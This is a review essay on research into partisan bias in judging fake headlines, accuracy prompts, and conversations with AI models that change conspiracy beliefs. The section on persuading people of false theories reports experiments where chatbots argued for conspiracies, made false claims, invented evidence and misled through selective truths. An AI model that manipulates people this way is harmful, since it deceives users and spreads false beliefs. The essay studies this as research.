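### Better discernment and partisan bias together

The dispute over fake headlines is partly about what to measure. In their 2019 paper, Pennycook and Rand found that people were better at telling true headlines from false ones when the headlines favoured their own side. The difference was 0.32 standard deviations in the first study and 0.18 in the second. If partisanship blinded people to the truth, we would expect them to do worse on these headlines. Yet the same people rated false headlines as more accurate when those headlines favoured their side.

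These findings may seem to conflict, but they don't. The ratings below are invented, on the same scale from 1 to 4:

| Invented ratings | True headlines | False headlines | Truth discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordant | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Discordant | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

This reader's discernment is better for concordant headlines (1.0) than for discordant ones (0.8). She also rates concordant headlines higher on average (2.5 against 2.1), so she has a partisan bias of 0.4. A favourable slant raises her belief in false stories by 0.3. Her discernment is better for concordant headlines only because the slant raises her belief in true stories more, by 0.5.

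Pennycook and Rand's review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* played down partisanship, partly because people are better at telling true headlines from false ones when the headlines fit their politics. Bertram Gawronski, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, objected in the same journal in 2021 that this ability doesn't measure partisan bias, so it can't show how much partisanship shapes belief. Pennycook and Rand replied that partisan bias doesn't explain why people fail to tell fake news from real news, and that it could come from prior beliefs.

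Pennycook and Rand were answering a different question from Gawronski. Their measure is the right one for finding out why some readers can't tell true stories from false ones. But any explanation of why a Trump supporter believes a particular false story about Clinton has to include the extra credence he gives it because it is about her. Gawronski is right on that question, and "not biased" in the title of the 2019 paper is too strong.

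The psychologist Tom Stafford reanalysed Pennycook and Rand's data in *A light reanalysis of Pennycook, G., and Rand, D. G. (2018)* using d′ ("d prime"), which compares how often a person accepts true stories with how often they accept false ones. He too found better discernment for concordant headlines. In the first study, this advantage seemed larger among people with higher CRT scores, which he called the opposite of what motivated reasoning predicts. But d′ leaves out people's general willingness to believe, so his reanalysis also can't rule out the kind of bias Gawronski had in mind.

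Stafford's reanalysis is more useful against another of Kahan's suggestions, that the data show nobody falls for fake news. The average ratings of the false headlines were low, but when Stafford counted how many false stories each participant had rated as accurate, he found that most people had accepted at least some. The low averages therefore hid many individual mistakes, although an "accurate" rating in a survey may be a guess rather than a firm belief.

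### How much partisanship matters for headlines

Gawronski and three colleagues later measured discernment and partisan bias separately in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, using political statements in one study and statements about COVID-19 vaccines in another. Discernment and bias both helped explain who believed false claims. People with higher CRT scores were better at telling true from false, but CRT scores had no consistent relationship with partisan bias.

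The team also tested possible explanations for the bias. If people are protecting their place in a group, the bias should be stronger in those who have a high need to belong or who identify closely with like-minded people. If it comes from confident prior beliefs, it should be weaker in people who readily admit that they might be wrong. None of these traits predicted the bias consistently across the two studies. The samples were fairly small (the first study aimed for 250 people), so the team may have missed modest effects. Still, the results give little support to either explanation.

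In a preregistered study of 2,622 Americans, published in *Judgment and Decision Making*, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) found that a tendency to favour one's own side and political conservatism were both strongly associated with susceptibility to misinformation, and that cognitive reflection mattered less. They concluded that an account combining partisanship and reasoning fit the results better than the classical reasoning account did.

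The link with conservatism is hard to interpret, because conservatives may do worse for reasons unrelated to defending their side. In the meta-analysis *Susceptibility to Online Misinformation*, Republicans were worse than Democrats at telling true headlines from false ones (β = −0.42). Sultan and his co-authors point out that Republicans see more articles from unreliable websites and that false news tends to favour conservative positions.

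The meta-analysis is the best evidence on partisan bias. People were more inclined to call a headline true if it agreed with their politics (β = 0.29, 95% interval 0.22 to 0.37), and Democrats and Republicans didn't differ in this. Agreement had no clear effect on how well they told true headlines from false ones. Familiarity may explain some of the bias, since people have probably seen more of the news that suits their politics, and participants in the six studies that measured familiarity judged familiar headlines to be much truer.

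The meta-analysis found stronger partisan bias among people with higher CRT scores (β = 0.16, from 0.09 to 0.24). This is the best support for Kahan in the research on headlines, and it came from far more data than any single experiment. But Sultan and his co-authors urge caution because the effect is small, and they can't explain why large studies designed to find such an effect have failed to. The effect also doesn't necessarily mean that thinking makes people more partisan, since extra time to think didn't widen the gap in Bago and colleagues' experiment.

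Reflective people can have a wider partisan gap without falling for more of their own side's fake news. They were better at spotting false headlines and more sceptical of headlines in general. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people with low CRT scores rate false headlines 2.2 when the headlines favour their side and 2.0 when they favour the other, while people with high scores rate them 1.9 and 1.5. The high scorers have the larger gap, but they are still less likely to believe a false story that favours their side.

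## What changes minds: accuracy prompts and conversations with AI

If inattention is part of the problem, reminding people to think about accuracy should help, even without giving them new facts. Pennycook, Rand and their colleagues call such a reminder an accuracy prompt. They have mainly tested how these prompts affect what people share, which can be very different from what people believe.

In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021), Pennycook, Epstein, Mosleh, Rand and colleagues asked some people whether headlines were accurate and others whether they would consider sharing them. Whether a headline was true strongly affected the accuracy ratings but had little effect on people's willingness to share it. One false headline was about the arrest of over 500 "migrant caravaners" with suicide vests. Only 16% of Republicans rated it accurate, but 51% of the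 Republicans asked about sharing said they would consider it.

Most participants nevertheless said it was important to share only accurate news. The team's explanation is that people on social media are thinking about other things, such as how their friends will react. In another experiment, some participants judged each headline's accuracy just before deciding whether to share it. From the results, the team estimated that inattention explained about half of the sharing of false headlines, that mistaken belief explained about a third, and that people knew the headline was false in only about 16% of cases.

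The team then tried a prompt on Twitter. They privately messaged 5,379 users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that fact-checkers rate as untrustworthy, and asked how accurate they thought a single non-political headline was. Afterwards, the average quality of the news sources these users shared rose by 4.8%, according to 1Cademy's notes on the paper. This is a small change, but it came from one message unrelated to the stories they later shared.

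Jon Roozenbeek and two colleagues got a weaker result in 2021 when they repeated one of the team's experiments on COVID-19 headlines. They found no effect of the prompt among their first 701 participants, but a small, statistically significant one after they expanded the sample to 1,583. The difference between people's willingness to share true and false headlines was 0.14 standard deviations with the prompt and 0.10 without it.

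Pennycook and Rand responded in 2022 by pooling all 20 of their group's relevant experiments, with 26,863 participants. Prompts reduced intentions to share false headlines by 10% relative to the control groups. If 30% of people would otherwise share a false story, about 27% would after a prompt. The analysis included experiments that had failed, so it is good evidence that the effect exists, though all the data came from one group.

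These results support the idea that people often share without thinking, but they are much weaker evidence about why people believe false stories. A prompt helps people who would doubt a story if they stopped to consider it, but those who have considered it and think it is true will probably still share it. The prompts also worked better on more reflective people, which is a drawback if the aim is to help those who think least.

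### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) tried to change beliefs themselves. Psychologists have often argued that people hold conspiracy theories because the theories meet a need, such as certainty or belonging to a group. If so, facts should make little difference. Costello and his co-authors suspected that earlier attempts had failed because the facts were too general. Two people can believe the same theory for different reasons, and committed believers often know more about the details than the people arguing with them.

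A language model can respond to each person's own reasons for a belief. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100. The model was then given their reasons and rating and instructed to persuade them that the theory was wrong. After three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average, participants rated the same sentence again. A control group had a similar conversation with the AI about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

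In the first study, which analysed 774 believers, the AI dialogue reduced belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation did. The difference in a second, larger study was 12.3 points. In relative terms, belief fell by about 20% in both studies. The team contacted the first study's participants again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change from their ratings just after the conversation. About 14% didn't complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had gone back to their original beliefs, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

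A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims, taken from example conversations on 11 kinds of conspiracy theory, and rated 127 true and one misleading. A few participants had named conspiracies that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control programme. The AI didn't significantly reduce belief in these, but there were too few cases to conclude much more.

In 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper, a notice that warns readers about possible problems while the journal investigates. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the authors had told the journal they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of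 the original 2,190. The reduction is still about 20%, though more detailed figures, such as the 16.8 points, may change slightly.

The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the main finding in two experiments at Dartmouth College, as Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

Despite the 20% reduction in belief, most participants in the first study still thought after the conversation that their theory was at least as likely to be true as false. 27% rated it below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% in the control group. The effect was only 5.8 points among people who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world.

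Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) raise a related criticism in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. They point out that the most common topic in the 2024 study was the assassination of John F. Kennedy, which probably matters little to most people's lives today. So they ran their own experiment on conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Belief fell by 7 points after a conversation with a chatbot and rose by almost 1 point in the control group. AI dialogues therefore seem to work on more personal topics too, but less well than the headline figure suggests.

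### Why the conversations work

Costello, Pennycook and Rand followed up with *Just the facts* (2025), an experiment on 1,297 people that varied features of the conversation across eight treatment groups. The AI still reduced belief under most of the changes. The team later said the experiment showed that relevant facts and evidence were the key ingredient. People's own explanations support this. Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* quotes a preprint in which participants who felt persuaded "overwhelmingly cited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach". But people don't always know what persuaded them, so the experiment is better evidence.

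People might also listen to an AI because it seems neutral, or because admitting a mistake to a machine is less embarrassing. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this by telling some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, though all were talking to GPT-4o. The label made no significant difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and belief in other poorly supported claims, such as pseudoscience, fell by about 5.

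The test was imperfect because only 45% of the people in the "expert" group clearly wrote about their partner as a human, and 21% suspected an AI. When Ballot and colleagues used both labels, however, belief fell nearly twice as much among people who thought they were talking to a human. That comparison is also imperfect, because the team excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. Such people may be harder to persuade in general, though they didn't differ from the rest in age, education or initial belief. Neither experiment suggests that people change their minds because they are talking to a machine.

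If an AI changes minds mainly by presenting facts, it should struggle when hardly any facts are available. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the fatal shooting of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They ran one experiment within two weeks of each event, with 472 and 1,042 people who suspected a conspiracy. Some discussed the suspected conspiracy with an AI, some read a list of 15 checked facts, and some debated cats and dogs with the AI.

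In both experiments, the AI reduced belief by about 7 points more than the conversation about pets did. It also reduced belief more than the list of facts did, by 5.6 points in the Trump experiment and 6.5 points in the Kirk experiment. In the Trump conversations, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI used less evidence than it had in conversations about older theories. It more often urged caution, asked people what would change their minds, and recommended credible sources.

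This complicates, but doesn't refute, the claim that facts matter most. The AI chose its own approach, so the experiments can't show which parts of the conversation worked. Costello and colleagues suggest that belief in new conspiracy theories may also be easier to weaken because believers have little evidence for them either.

### Persuading people of false theories

The 2024 paper warned that the same method might persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that it does. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to an AI instructed to argue either for or against it.

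The first three experiments used GPT-4o. One used a version without its usual safeguards, one used the standard version, and one used the standard version with an added instruction to make only accurate claims. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
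| Without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, with accuracy instruction | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Without the accuracy instruction, the AI was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. The standard safeguards made no real difference. People also rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it was promoting a theory, perhaps because they already half believed it.

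Telling the AI to be accurate cut the increase in belief by roughly two-thirds, partly because the AI sometimes ended up arguing against the theory. Some increase remained because an AI can mislead people with true statements by leaving out context. In the experiment with the standard model, belief still rose by 11.5 points in the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate. Checking individual claims, as the fact-checker did for the 2024 paper, therefore can't show that a whole argument is sound.

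The fourth experiment tested four leading models of early 2026 and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by between 16 and 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. The difference shows that developers can build an AI that resists such instructions, though three of the four had not.

In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the AI's false claims lowered belief to 6 points below its starting level. When the AI argued against a theory, 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

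Willingness to share a theory again differed from belief in it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When the AI argued for it, that proportion rose by less than 9 points with every model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they come to believe, although nobody in the experiment posted anything.

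### What this means for the 2019 account

Costello, Pennycook and Rand connect the conversations to their earlier work. In their 2024 paper, they write that the results fit a view that gives "a central role for analytic thinking in protecting against epistemically suspect beliefs and behaviors". They argue that people responded to evidence, and that the change lasted two months because people had thought seriously about what the AI wrote. The 2026 paper on the two shootings likewise says its findings support "the important role that critical thinking plays" in protecting people against conspiracy theories.

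The results count against a strong form of motivated reasoning, in which people reject any evidence that threatens a belief they want to keep. They count less against Kahan's view, because believing most conspiracy theories doesn't signal party membership.

Claims that Democrats stole the 2020 election are a better test. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who endorsed such claims. Talking with an AI that fact-checked their claim reduced people's confidence in it, compared with an unrelated conversation or a simple statement that the claim was wrong. A version that also appealed to people's values worked about as well. The strongest believers changed the most, although their confidence also had the most room to fall. In the experiments on the Trump and Kirk shootings, how much people changed their minds did not differ reliably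 by party.

Kahan could still reply that a private conversation with an AI doesn't put people's social standing at risk. A Republican can admit some doubt in an anonymous survey and still say at dinner that the election was stolen. Kahan could also point out that the AI had less effect on people whose theory was central to their worldview. But those people may simply have had more reasons to believe it, and the same problem of prior belief affects his own experiments.

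Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that people can change their minds when someone gives them good arguments. This doesn't show that they held the belief because they were too lazy to think it through, and the 2024 paper gives reasons to doubt that explanation. It describes committed believers as often very knowledgeable about their theory, and suggests that earlier corrections failed because nobody had offered good enough counterevidence. A person who has spent years reading about the Kennedy assassination may be badly informed, but doesn't fit the 2019 paper's picture of an inattentive reader.

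In the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, people had the same kind of conversation whether the AI argued for a theory or against it, but their beliefs moved in opposite directions depending on what the AI told them. There is no obvious reason to think that one group was lazier than the other. Pennycook and Rand had already accepted that reflection can only work with the information a person has, and in these conversations the information seems to matter more than the amount of thinking.

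A defender of the laziness account could answer that the AI does the thinking people should have done themselves. Boissin and colleagues come close to saying this when they credit the AI with "taking on the cognitive labor of debunking". But the AI also supplies facts that participants may never have seen, so its success can't show that they would have reached the same conclusion by thinking harder.

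A more direct test is to make people think harder without giving them new evidence. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (2023) reviewed four comparisons in which researchers used short tasks to encourage analytic thinking. The tasks reduced belief in conspiracy theories only slightly. According to PsyPost, a later meta-analysis found that arguments about specific details, such as dates and numbers, worked better than general encouragement to be sceptical. These findings suggest that missing information is a large part of the problem, though a short task may not make people think very hard.

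Missing information can't be the whole explanation either, because people who read the list of 15 facts about the Trump or Kirk shooting changed their minds less than people who talked to the AI. The list may not have answered their particular reasons for suspecting a conspiracy. Or they may only have skimmed it, in which case Pennycook and Rand would still be partly right.
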